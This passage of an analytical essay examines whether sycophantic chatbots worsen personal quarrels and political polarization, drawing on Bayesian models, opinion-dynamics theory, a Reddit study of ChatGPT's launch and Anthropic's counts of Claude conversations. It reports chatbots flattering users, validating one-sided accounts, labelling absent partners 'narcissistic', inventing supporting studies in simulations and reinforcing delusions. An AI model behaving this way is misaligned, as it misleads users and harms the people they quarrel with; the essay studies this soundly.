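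Chatbots also answer users' questions, whereas feeds show posts that users didn't ask for. Someone scrolling through 267 posts may barely notice the 18 about politics, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel spends the whole conversation on it and reads replies to their own words. The small effects of feeds may therefore understate how much a chatbot can affect the few people who discuss a particular conflict with it at length. However, most people rarely ask a chatbot about politics, and those who do can ask for the other side's best argument.

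A feed often makes people angry by showing them opponents at their worst, whereas a chatbot doesn't have to show them opponents at all. In Cheng's experiments on quarrels, the affirming chatbot rarely brought up the other person's point of view. Leaving opponents out removes one cause of hostility, the stream of insults from the other side, but it also removes the chance of coming across an opponent who is reasonable, funny or talking about everyday life. Even on Facebook, about one post in seven came from the other side.

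Finally, a private chat has no audience to repost Maya's complaint or reward her for making it angrier, so chatbots are probably less likely than feeds to turn private anger into a public fight. But Maya can copy the chatbot's best paragraph about Jonas into the building's group chat, where it can spread like any other post.

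## How individual effects add up across a society

The last of the five premises is that individual shifts add up across a society rather than cancel out. Researchers cannot compare a country that has chatbots with an identical one that doesn't, so they have turned to mathematical models in which simulated people follow simple rules for changing their minds. In some models, sycophantic chatbots split people into camps that are certain of opposite views, while in others a chatbot that advises everyone draws people together. The results differ mostly because the models use different assumptions about how the chatbot picks its arguments and how people weigh them.

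### Surer users and an unchanged average

Suppose 1,000 townspeople each think there is a 60% chance that a rent cap helps tenants (view A) and a 40% chance that it doesn't (view B). Each of them tells a chatbot one of the two views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) assumes that people state each view with a probability equal to their belief in it, so about 600 say A and 400 say B. The chatbot replies with the kind of example that would be common if the user's view were true. The users are Bayesian, meaning they update their beliefs as probability theory prescribes, but they wrongly treat the example as a fair sample of the world.

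Suppose the chatbot can describe either a town where a cap worked or one where it failed. The cap works in 80% of towns if A is true and in 20% if B is true. The chatbot therefore tells a success story to 480 of the 600 people who said A and to 80 of the 400 who said B. Those 560 people go from 60% to about 86% sure of A. The other 440 hear about a failure and drop to about 27%. Average confidence in A across all 1,000 people is still 60%.

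This is no accident of the numbers. The users already expected a certain mix of success and failure stories, given their beliefs. A chatbot that draws its examples from those same beliefs delivers exactly that mix, so on average the stories can't move anyone. In symbols:

E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = p(h | d₀)

Here p(h | d₀) is how strongly people believe view h given what they already knew, d₁ is the chatbot's example, and E is the average over users and examples.

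Each user's own belief keeps moving with more replies, until about 600 people are certain of A and about 400 are certain of B. The average is still 0.6, but the variance (the average squared distance from that average) has risen from 0 to 0.24, even though nobody has learned anything about rents. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from real towns instead, all 1,000 users would eventually have reached the correct view.

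The unchanged average depends on people stating A and B in proportion to their beliefs. If all 1,000 people, each 60% sure of A, simply said A, the chatbot would make them all certain of it. A real town has people who lean each way, so a split is more likely, but the average could still drift. If 600 people are 60% sure of A and 400 are 60% sure of B, and each becomes certain of the view they lean toward, the average belief in A rises from 0.52 to 0.6. Sycophancy could therefore increase average belief in whichever view starts ahead, even if the chatbot isn't biased toward either view.

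### A number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them new numbers, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even. A tempting guess is "each number goes up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so seeing it doesn't help people choose between them, whereas 2, 8, 14 shows that the guess is wrong.

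| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Another version had instructions to praise people but none about the numbers, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. So the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

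The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because the chatbot's examples were the only new information people got. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors on tasks with a right answer, probably because it could explain the problem as well as supply examples. Batista and Griffiths also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so their experiment doesn't show that the ordinary chatbot left people worse off than working alone.

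### Why warnings and true facts are not enough

The users in this model don't suspect that the chatbot is choosing its examples to please them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who suspect this.

In their model, a user starts out undecided about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, she tells the chatbot which way she is leaning. The chatbot has two news items, perhaps a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. It replies either impartially, by passing on one of them at random, or sycophantically, by giving whatever will best support what she just said, including an invented study. She then updates her belief before the next round. The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level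 of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became sure of the wrong answer. This happened significantly more often when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when every reply was. In the other half, the same process made the user just as sure of the right answer, with no better reason to believe it.

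Banning false statements helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot limited to true news can still tell a worried user about the allergic reaction and leave out the study. She assumes the report was picked at random from the news, so she gives it too much weight.

Warning the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She used its replies to estimate how often it was sycophantic. Her estimates were right on average, and she went wrong much less often. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot, because the replies were informative often enough to be worth listening to and she couldn't tell which ones were sycophantic. Above that range, the flattery became obvious and she stopped trusting the chatbot.

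Oddly, when the two remedies were combined, warned users were misled more by a chatbot limited to true facts than by one that could make things up. Chandra's team suspects that wary users find the selective use of true facts harder to detect than fabrication.

Warnings helped these ideal users more than the banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment helped real ones, perhaps because few people keep a running estimate of how often their chatbot flatters them. In another respect, the model is too pessimistic, because its user has no other source of information for 100 rounds, whereas Maya can look at Jonas's sheets.

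There is some evidence of feedback between users and chatbots in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed chat logs from people who had developed delusions. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A model in which each influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Because the logs came from people who had developed delusions, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

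### A threshold for flattery

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) sums up the same feedback in one number, the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. Below a threshold, the user's skepticism outweighs this feedback, and they drift back towards an open mind. Above it, staying undecided becomes unstable, and the user slides towards either extreme. The threshold depends on how readily the user changes their mind unaided.

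If a user is safe only while the strength of a chatbot's echoing multiplied by the user's liking for flattery stays below a threshold of 1, then with an echo strength of 0.8, a user whose liking for flattery is 1.2 is safe (0.96), but one at 1.3 is not (1.04). If real people worked this way, a slightly more sycophantic update could push everyone just below the threshold over it, while most other people noticed nothing. Nobody has measured where this threshold is or whether it exists.

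### Averaging with friends

So far each simulated user has interacted only with a chatbot. The classic model of social influence, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, includes only people, each of whom repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their friends' opinions. For example, opinions might range from 0 (against the rent cap) to 1 (for it). If a Lark at 0.8 and an Owl at 0.2 are friends, and each gives their own opinion three-quarters of the weight, they move to 0.65 and 0.35 in one step.

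Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that this kind of averaging never increases the total disagreement among connected people, however strongly they prefer friends like themselves. They measured disagreement by adding up the squared differences in opinion between each pair of friends, with more weight on closer ties. In this model, like-minded friendships can slow agreement, but they can't push the camps apart. If the 600 townspeople certain of A and the 400 certain of B had friends on both sides, averaging would gradually bring their opinions back together.

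Real groups don't always behave this way. In the Colorado experiment, like-minded people became more extreme after talking to each other, which simple averaging can't easily explain. Dandekar and colleagues therefore added *biased assimilation*, the tendency to readily accept evidence for one's own view and look for flaws in the rest. In a well-known 1979 experiment, people on opposite sides of an issue moved further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

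For one person listening to one adviser, and giving their own view and the adviser equal weight, the rule is:

new opinion = (x + xᵇs) ÷ (1 + xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s))

Here x is the person's current opinion, s is how strongly the adviser supports the rent cap, and b is the person's bias. When b is 0, the rule is plain averaging.

We can use this to see how a Lark at 0.80 might respond to different chatbots. In the table, we roughly approximate s with the share of arguments on the user's side, which was 62% for Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot and 77% for their more sycophantic one.

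| Lark's bias (b) | Balanced chatbot (50%) | Ordinary chatbot (62%) | More sycophantic chatbot (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

An unbiased Lark becomes more moderate with the ordinary chatbot and hardly changes with the more sycophantic one, roughly as Conlon and Schwardmann found. A strongly biased Lark becomes more extreme even with a perfectly balanced chatbot, so how people weigh arguments can matter as much as how one-sided the arguments are. People may be close to unbiased about how to divide training time between two horses and much more biased about abortion. That would help explain why the experiments on political views found less moderation, but nobody has estimated b for people who use chatbots.

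Dandekar and colleagues also worked out how two equally large camps of such people influence each other over a long time. If their bias, b, is at least 1, the camps end up at opposite extremes, even if they mix a lot. With less bias, the outcome depends on how much they mix. If friendships are four times as likely within a camp as between camps, the camps reach agreement when b is below 0.4 and settle into lasting disagreement when it is between 0.4 and 1. The model is much simpler than any real town because everyone has the same bias and each camp starts with a single shared opinion. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes later versions that add a backfire effect.

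Dandekar and colleagues also compared ways that software can recommend items to suit people. Suppose 60% of a reader's books are red and 40% are blue. A program that picks one of her books at random and recommends a similar one keeps those proportions the same, as long as she is equally open to both colors. A program that always recommends the single most relevant book keeps offering red ones, so her share of red books grows even though she has no bias. A chatbot that always gave the most agreeable argument would be like the second program.

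### Flattered people who also conform

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulates social networks, the largest with 1,000 or more people, in which each person has a sycophantic chatbot. Each person's beliefs also drift towards those of the people they know, with some random variation.

Left alone, the network gets stuck in a false belief. Conformity keeps it from splitting into two camps, and the chosen settings make everyone twice as prone to adopt the false belief as to abandon it. Conformity counteracts extreme views in DeGroot's model, but here it helps sustain a shared mistake. For example, the tenants in Maya's building might wrongly suspect the landlord of secretly selling it, and each would hear from both a chatbot and the neighbors that the suspicion is reasonable.

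The researchers then turn a small share of the best-connected people into "teachers", who ignore the others and move steadily towards the truth. After a tipping point, the rest follow. If the teachers also start out badly mistaken, a few who learn fast do more good than many who learn slowly. That would favor one popular tenant who checks the property register today over ten who correct their views by the spring. But the teachers in the model can't be swayed by flattery or by their friends, while popular people in real buildings can be swayed by both.

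### One adviser for everyone

Maya's and Jonas's chatbots may disagree about who was at fault and still run on the same language model, drawing on the same facts and arguments. Millions of users therefore share a source of information, which they wouldn't if they each asked a different friend. This shared source moves their views towards a common center, even as sycophancy pulls each user back to the view they started with.

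Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that a chatbot's pull toward a common center can outweigh the effect of affirming each person's own leaning. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings from 1.03 to 0.81 standard deviations (SD). People's guesses about what other participants would choose also moved closer together, by 0.11 SD.

The gap between two groups is part of the spread in a population, because people within each group differ too. If half of the participants lean each way, and the differences within each half stay the same, narrowing the gap from 1.03 to 0.81 shrinks the overall spread by only about 5%.

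Common centers can form even when people never ask a chatbot for its opinion. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had language models improve people's social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to keep the meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions, for example in favor of gun control and against atheism. In the team's model, other people then read the edited opinion:

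edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × AI's neutral point

Suppose m is 0.9 and the AI's neutral point on the rent cap is 0.6. A Lark's post at 0.8 becomes 0.78 and an Owl's post at 0.2 becomes 0.24, so the two look closer than they are. The town's average opinion is 0.5 but appears to be 0.51. Readers then move their opinions toward what they read and write new posts, which the AI also edits. If everyone is equally influential and keeps a 20% weight on their original view, the average settles at about 0.53, a shift nearly three times as large as the one from the first round of edits. Tsirtsis's team compares the AI to an invisible neighbor who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

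When people's views converge, they don't necessarily converge on a neutral position. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models draw people towards the norms of well-off English speakers in rich countries. A town can become less divided by moving towards a view few of its residents held.

The center may also be inaccurate. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds to DeGroot's model an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds them back. If Larks are the majority and mostly talk to each other, their views already count for too much, and an AI that keeps retraining on current beliefs can give those views even more weight. In the model, no choice of training data reliably prevents this if the AI updates too fast. Several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a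 particular topic, do better than a single global one. The simulated people would have reached agreement even without an AI, so the model addresses how accurate the consensus is rather than whether one forms.

Personalized AI could make people's opinions less likely to converge. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt to an AI assistant and finds that a shared assistant can lead them all to one style, while personalized assistants can preserve a different style for each writer. The model is about language, but chatbots that remember each user's opinions could preserve differences of opinion in much the same way.

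*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, with and without a chatbot to consult. A neutral chatbot changed the average rating by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in like-minded groups and by 0.07 in mixed ones. The researchers think it interrupted the process by which similar people reinforce each other's views. A chatbot that sided with or against the user had more influence when it was given the user's profile. However, the study measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the middle, and its participants were language models rather than people.

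People simulated by language models may be a poor guide to real ones. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had language models debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Mixed networks tended to converge, and networks that linked like-minded agents could stay divided, as in many older models of opinion dynamics. But the results depended heavily on which language model simulated the people.

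### Where the models get their numbers

| Model | Main assumption | Where opinions end up | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Users take agreeable examples for fair evidence | Certain, but split | Algebra, plus the puzzle experiment |
| Chandra and colleagues | Ideal reasoners hear only from the chatbot | Some sure of the truth, others of a falsehood | Chosen to be plausible |
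| Ghosh and colleagues, with a network | Flattered users also conform to people they know | One shared false belief, unless teachers step in | Chosen |
| Dandekar and colleagues | People favor evidence for their own view | Extremes, lasting disagreement or agreement | Theorems |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | AI edits what people say to each other | Shifted towards the AI's neutral point | Measured AI edits and a real social network |
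| Acemoglu and colleagues | One AI learns from everyone and advises everyone | Agreement, possibly on something false | Theorems |

None of these teams fitted its model to records of how chatbot users' opinions changed over time. Tsirtsis and colleagues come closest, but they measured only how the AI changed the posts and not how the posts affected readers. *Social Physics* (2026) points out that data on people's opinions are usually hard to collect, and that such models are mainly useful for isolating mechanisms.

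The models show that sycophancy can split a population without changing its average opinion, and that a shared adviser can shift the average without causing a split. They can't show which is happening in any actual country.

### Diluting an effect

Simple arithmetic can show roughly how large a population-level effect might be. In Cheng's study of real quarrels, repair intention was 0.49 points lower with the affirming chatbot than with the critical one. If people take 10% of their quarrels to an affirming chatbot and the effect is the same in each, average repair intention across all quarrels falls by about 0.05 points. This is probably an overestimate, because most people would not otherwise consult a critical chatbot.

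This calculation treats each person separately, but a quarrel involves two people. Suppose each has a 10% chance of asking a chatbot, regardless of what the other does. Both will ask in 1% of quarrels, and at least one will in 19%. If the chance rises to 50%, both will ask in 25% of quarrels. A fivefold increase in use produces 25 times as many quarrels in which both sides have been affirmed. In the example of the €10,000 loan, those were the only cases in which a deal became impossible. The harm could therefore grow much faster than use, and could look negligible in early figures.

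### Small shifts and extreme cases

A small change in an average can also come with a proportionally larger change in the number of extreme cases. Suppose people's unwillingness to make up after a quarrel follows a normal distribution, and everyone shifts by 0.1 standard deviations.

| Distance above the old average | Share beyond it before | Share beyond it after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
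| 0 SD | 50.0% | 54.0% | 8% |
| 1 SD | 15.9% | 18.4% | 16% |
| 2 SD | 2.3% | 2.9% | 26% |
| 3 SD | 0.13% | 0.19% | 38% |

In a country of 100 million adults, about 600,000 more people would fall beyond 2 SD. If family estrangements and lawsuits over hedges come mostly from that group, both could become noticeably more common even if the typical person hardly changed.

This effect also shrinks when only some people are affected. The difference in Cheng's study was about 0.25 SD. If only 10% of people shift by that much and everyone else stays the same, the share beyond 2 SD rises from 2.28% to 2.45%, an increase of about 170,000 people in the same country.

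Sycophancy would push the political opinions of Larks and Owls in opposite directions, so the spread of opinion matters more than the average. If the spread grows by 5%, the share of people more than 2 SD from the center, on either side, rises from 4.6% to 5.7%. If it shrinks by 5%, as in the rough calculation from Conlon and Schwardmann's results, the share falls to 3.5%. A depolarizing chatbot would therefore change the share of people at the extremes about as much as a polarizing one.

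These figures all assume a bell curve. They also assume that people at the extremes respond like everyone else, which may be wrong. Someone who is already furious may have little room to get angrier, or may be the person who asks a chatbot about the same quarrel every night. Among the 800 people in Cheng's study of real quarrels, we would expect only about 18 to be beyond 2 SD, which is too few to tell whether they respond differently.

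## What data from real use show so far

Models and bell curves can't show whether chatbots have already changed how people treat each other. One team has looked for a change in political argument by studying millions of online comments. Anthropic has begun to count how often its chatbot takes a user's side against someone in their private life who isn't part of the conversation.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

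OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, compared comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest forum for political discussion, from the three months before the release and the three months after it. Political talk may vary with the seasons, so they made the same comparison for the year before, when nobody had ChatGPT. Their estimate of its effect is the difference between the two changes:

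effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

The data cover 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors who each commented at least once between June and the start of December 2021.

The team scored each comment's political leaning by counting words and phrases that one party uses more than the other in the US Congress. Republicans there, for example, prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". Scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The team labeled each commenter liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning based on their average score from June to the start of December 2021.

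By this measure, ChatGPT made liberal-leaning authors' comments 0.0030 points more liberal and conservative-leaning authors' comments 0.0026 points more conservative. These shifts are tiny, but most comments score so close to zero that a typical comment on either side would move into the most extreme 30% on its side. If the result holds up, it is the most direct evidence so far of a population-level effect on polarization.

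### A change in the year before ChatGPT

The study's own estimates give a reason for doubt. The published coefficients show how much the comments changed from autumn to winter in each year:

| Authors | Change in 2021–22, without ChatGPT | Change in 2022–23, with ChatGPT | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Neutral | +0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
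| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Liberal-leaning, infrequent commenters | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Conservative-leaning, infrequent commenters | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

When ChatGPT arrived, neither camp moved much. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous year, when both camps moved towards the middle. The study's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that, without ChatGPT, both would have moved towards the middle again in 2022–23.

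A more likely explanation is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusual scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose someone with mixed views happens to write about the "death tax" twice in October 2021. The team labels that person conservative-leaning because of those two comments, which also count towards the person's average for autumn 2021. In December the person writes about something else and seems to have become more moderate. This can distort the 2021–22 comparison because the labeling period includes autumn 2021, but that period was long over by autumn 2022.

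Several details fit regression to the mean. The estimated effect was nearly four times as large among people who had made fewer than about 20 comments in the labeling period, and chance affects averages most when they are based on few comments. Neutral commenters hardly changed. The team also found that the two camps diverged immediately after the launch. Regression to the mean would produce a break at the same point, because the labeling period had ended almost exactly a year earlier.

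The team checked for polarization before the real launch by pretending that ChatGPT had come out a year, six months or three weeks earlier, and found none. But the checks were for a widening that began too soon, and the problem here is a narrowing in the comparison year. Labeling authors only by their comments from June to August 2021 would be a better check, because those months fall outside both comparisons.

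In August 2026, Wang and colleagues released a revised working paper with the same conclusion. In the January abstract, they wrote that liberals became more liberal. In the new one, they wrote that liberal-leaning authors "posted increasingly liberal comments". The new wording is more accurate because the study measures what people write, not what they think. Someone who picks up the phrase "death tax" from a chatbot or a news story will score as more conservative even if their opinion of the estate tax hasn't changed.

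It is also unclear how well the scale separates the two sides. By its measure, conservative-leaning authors wrote about half of the comments, which is surprising for a forum with a liberal reputation. Many of them may have been liberals quoting Republican phrases to attack them.

### Which comments did ChatGPT write?

Reddit doesn't record whether someone used a chatbot to write a comment, so Wang's team used an OpenAI detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. They counted a comment as ChatGPT's if that probability was below 30%. They also looked at comment length and perplexity, a measure of how hard the wording is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to be longer and more predictable.

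The paper calls this tool a ChatGPT detector, but the report it cites dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed. The results are not very convincing either. According to the study, infrequent commenters probably started using ChatGPT, because their writing looked more like AI text than the previous year's pattern would predict. Yet from autumn 2022 to the following winter, the average probability that they had written their own comments rose by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. Their comments stayed about the same length.

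The study's explanation for the polarization depends on this detector. Replies that the detector attributed to ChatGPT leaned the same way as the post or comment they answered, whatever the replier's own politics, and did so more strongly than replies it attributed to humans. This tendency made a liberal's reply to another liberal more liberal and a liberal's reply to a conservative more conservative, but the study found the first effect larger overall. The study calls the pattern consistent with sycophancy.

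This would be an odd kind of sycophancy, because the person who wrote the post isn't the chatbot's user. If a Lark asks ChatGPT to help answer an Owl's post about rents, a sycophantic chatbot should help the Lark attack it. The study instead found that such replies moved towards the Owl's side. The chatbot may have reused words from the post, in which case "It's silly to call this a death tax" would count as a conservative comment. The team could test whether ChatGPT causes the echo by running the detector on comments from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If the comments it flags echo the original posts just as strongly, the cause must be something other than ChatGPT.

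### Politer comments

Hostility in the comments fell after ChatGPT's release, and this time the change happened in the right year. The estimated drop was about three times as large among frequent commenters as among infrequent ones. But frequent commenters showed less sign of using ChatGPT, so polite AI drafts probably don't explain most of the drop. The midterm elections on 8 November 2022 might explain most of it, because the "before" months covered the campaign and people may have calmed down once it was over. The drop in toxicity, a related measure, was only borderline significant for frequent liberal commenters and not significant for infrequent commenters.

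Even if chatbots did make the comments politer, the people posting them may dislike the other side as much as ever. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four language models continue or answer Twitter and Reddit posts about climate change, and all four toned down negative emotions. A Lark who despises Owls could therefore use a chatbot to send them a courteous reply. Owls might still benefit, since people who saw fewer hostile posts in Piccardi's experiment on X felt slightly warmer towards the other party.

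An overall measure of hostility also can't show affective polarization, because it doesn't separate hostility towards opponents from hostility towards allies. If the first fell from 30 to 25 and the second from 20 to 15, the forum would be politer, but the gap would still be 10. *Be Nice or Leave Me Alone* (Marchal, 2022) made a more suitable comparison on the same forum and found that exchanges between political opponents were significantly more negative than those between like-minded users.

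The Reddit data end three months after ChatGPT's launch. By March 2026, 39% of Americans had used AI to understand politics, according to a poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Newer data could therefore show a larger or different effect. But newer data are also further from the last year without chatbots, which makes comparison harder.

### What Claude tells people about others

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead users to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because the conversations usually don't show what happened to the user afterwards.

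To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a mild case rated as moderate would still pass.

In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 8% had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% in software development. The 8% also includes conversations in which people simply kept asking Claude what to do, so it is not the share of quarrels in which Claude wrongly took the user's side.

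The study gives no separate rate for one-sided accounts of other people, but they come up repeatedly. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it most often did so by validating what the user already thought, and the most common subject was what someone else thought or felt. When it acted as a moral judge, it mostly judged people in the user's life. In some long conversations about romantic relationships, it called partners "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and told users to leave or block them. Users asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

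Claude also helped people act on its advice. It wrote some users complete messages to send to a romantic interest, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours. In one group of about 50 cases, users reported sending partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached, and many regretted it. A typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". The consequences included worse conflicts and damaged relationships.

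The most useful rate for quarrels comes from Anthropic's April 2026 guidance study. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations in which people sought guidance about relationships, compared with 9% of all personal guidance conversations. One common form was agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Users challenged Claude more often about relationships than about other topics, and it was twice as likely to be sycophantic when challenged (18% against 9% across all topics). If Claude first asks Maya how the evening looked to Jonas, she may get a more flattering answer by objecting.

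Combining the April study's rates, sycophantic relationship advice appeared in about one in 560 of all Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale of their own findings with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. The same calculation for both studies gives:

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic guidance about a relationship | 0.18% | 180,000 |
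| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

These numbers are large enough to matter, but they aren't counts of damaged relationships. Most of the severe distortion may be unrelated to quarrels, since it includes delusions about surveillance and divine missions. The last two rows are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message often don't return to tell the chatbot.

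Claude's rates also may not hold for other chatbots, which have different users and behave differently. Even for Claude, the rates can change quickly. In a test based on old conversations that had gone wrong, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Like Claude, the classifiers had access only to the user's side. If a partner really was abusive, "you should leave" may have been good advice.

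Sharma's team also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, even within the riskiest topics. The cause is unclear. People may have become more open about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, except when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Someone may give a thumbs-up when the chatbot writes a firm message to an ex and regret the message only after the ex replies.

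*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected Reddit posts about ChatGPT. Some users warned that constant validation can make people feel justified in cutting others off. Another user defended a woman who had found ChatGPT's uncritical support helpful during her divorce. These posts can't show how common either experience is.

### How long effects last

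Most of the effects in this debate are small shifts in attitude, which matter only if they last or keep recurring. The best-known longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person a text chatbot or one of two voice versions. They also assigned each person personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

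None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or compulsive use of it. An earlier version of the paper reported small differences, such as slightly less loneliness with the voice versions, so those findings don't seem robust. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In the earlier version, Fang and colleagues found that heavier users ended up lonelier and socialized less, even after accounting for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start.

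This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Someone who goes through a breakup in the second week may feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The study had no group without a chatbot, and it didn't vary how much the chatbot affirmed users or whose side it took. It is therefore weak evidence about quarrels, but it suggests that researchers should pay particular attention to the heaviest users.

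Ibrahim and colleagues did vary affirmation in the three-week trial that found slightly lower satisfaction with other people. Over the 12 conversations, users of the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but their certainty about their own views stayed flat or declined slightly. This is some evidence against the idea that people become surer of themselves with each chat. But participants chose from a list of 16 topics, so the trial doesn't show what happens when someone like Maya discusses the same problem, such as the pans, in all 12 conversations.

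Experiments on persuasion have followed people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a chatbot tried to change British adults' views on political issues, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after a similar conversation. The effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

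Not every effect fades this way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), changes in moral judgments were still present two weeks after a conversation, and if anything slightly larger. But the study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely statistically significant. Kim and colleagues found that the effects of conversations meant to reduce polarization were less durable.

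The persuasive chatbots argued for an assigned position, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports the position a person already holds. The effect of sycophancy might last longer. If a chatbot talks a Lark out of supporting the rent cap, her friends may talk her back into it, but if it strengthens her support, they will probably agree with her.

Repeated use could also renew an effect before it fades. Suppose the Lark has one chat a month, each chat makes her view 3 points more extreme, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. The total shift would be 3 points after the first chat and 4.2 after the second, and it would level off at 5. More frequent chats would push her view further, unless they mostly repeated arguments she had already heard. Participants in the persuasion experiments didn't keep discussing the issue with the researchers' chatbot, so those experiments can't show whether the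 effects of repeated chats build up in this way.

No study has yet followed people's political attitudes or their quarrels through months of ordinary chatbot use. The closest is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month survey of adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Greater use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the order was reversed, and people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one of the survey's four rounds, and 979 completed all of them. A similar survey could also ask people whether they had fallen out with anyone since the last round,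 whether they had discussed it with a chatbot, and whether they were speaking again.

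## Which indicators could detect an effect early

An early indicator has to show a change while there is still time to reverse it. A year-long survey of people's quarrels would be very useful, but before it ended, companies would probably have replaced the models it studied.

We can ask four questions about any candidate indicator. Does it change early, before friendships and marriages have ended? Is it specific to AI affirmation, or would a recession or a new law change it too? Do we know how much it normally varies, so that we can tell a real change from an ordinary bad year? Can people outside the AI companies get the data?

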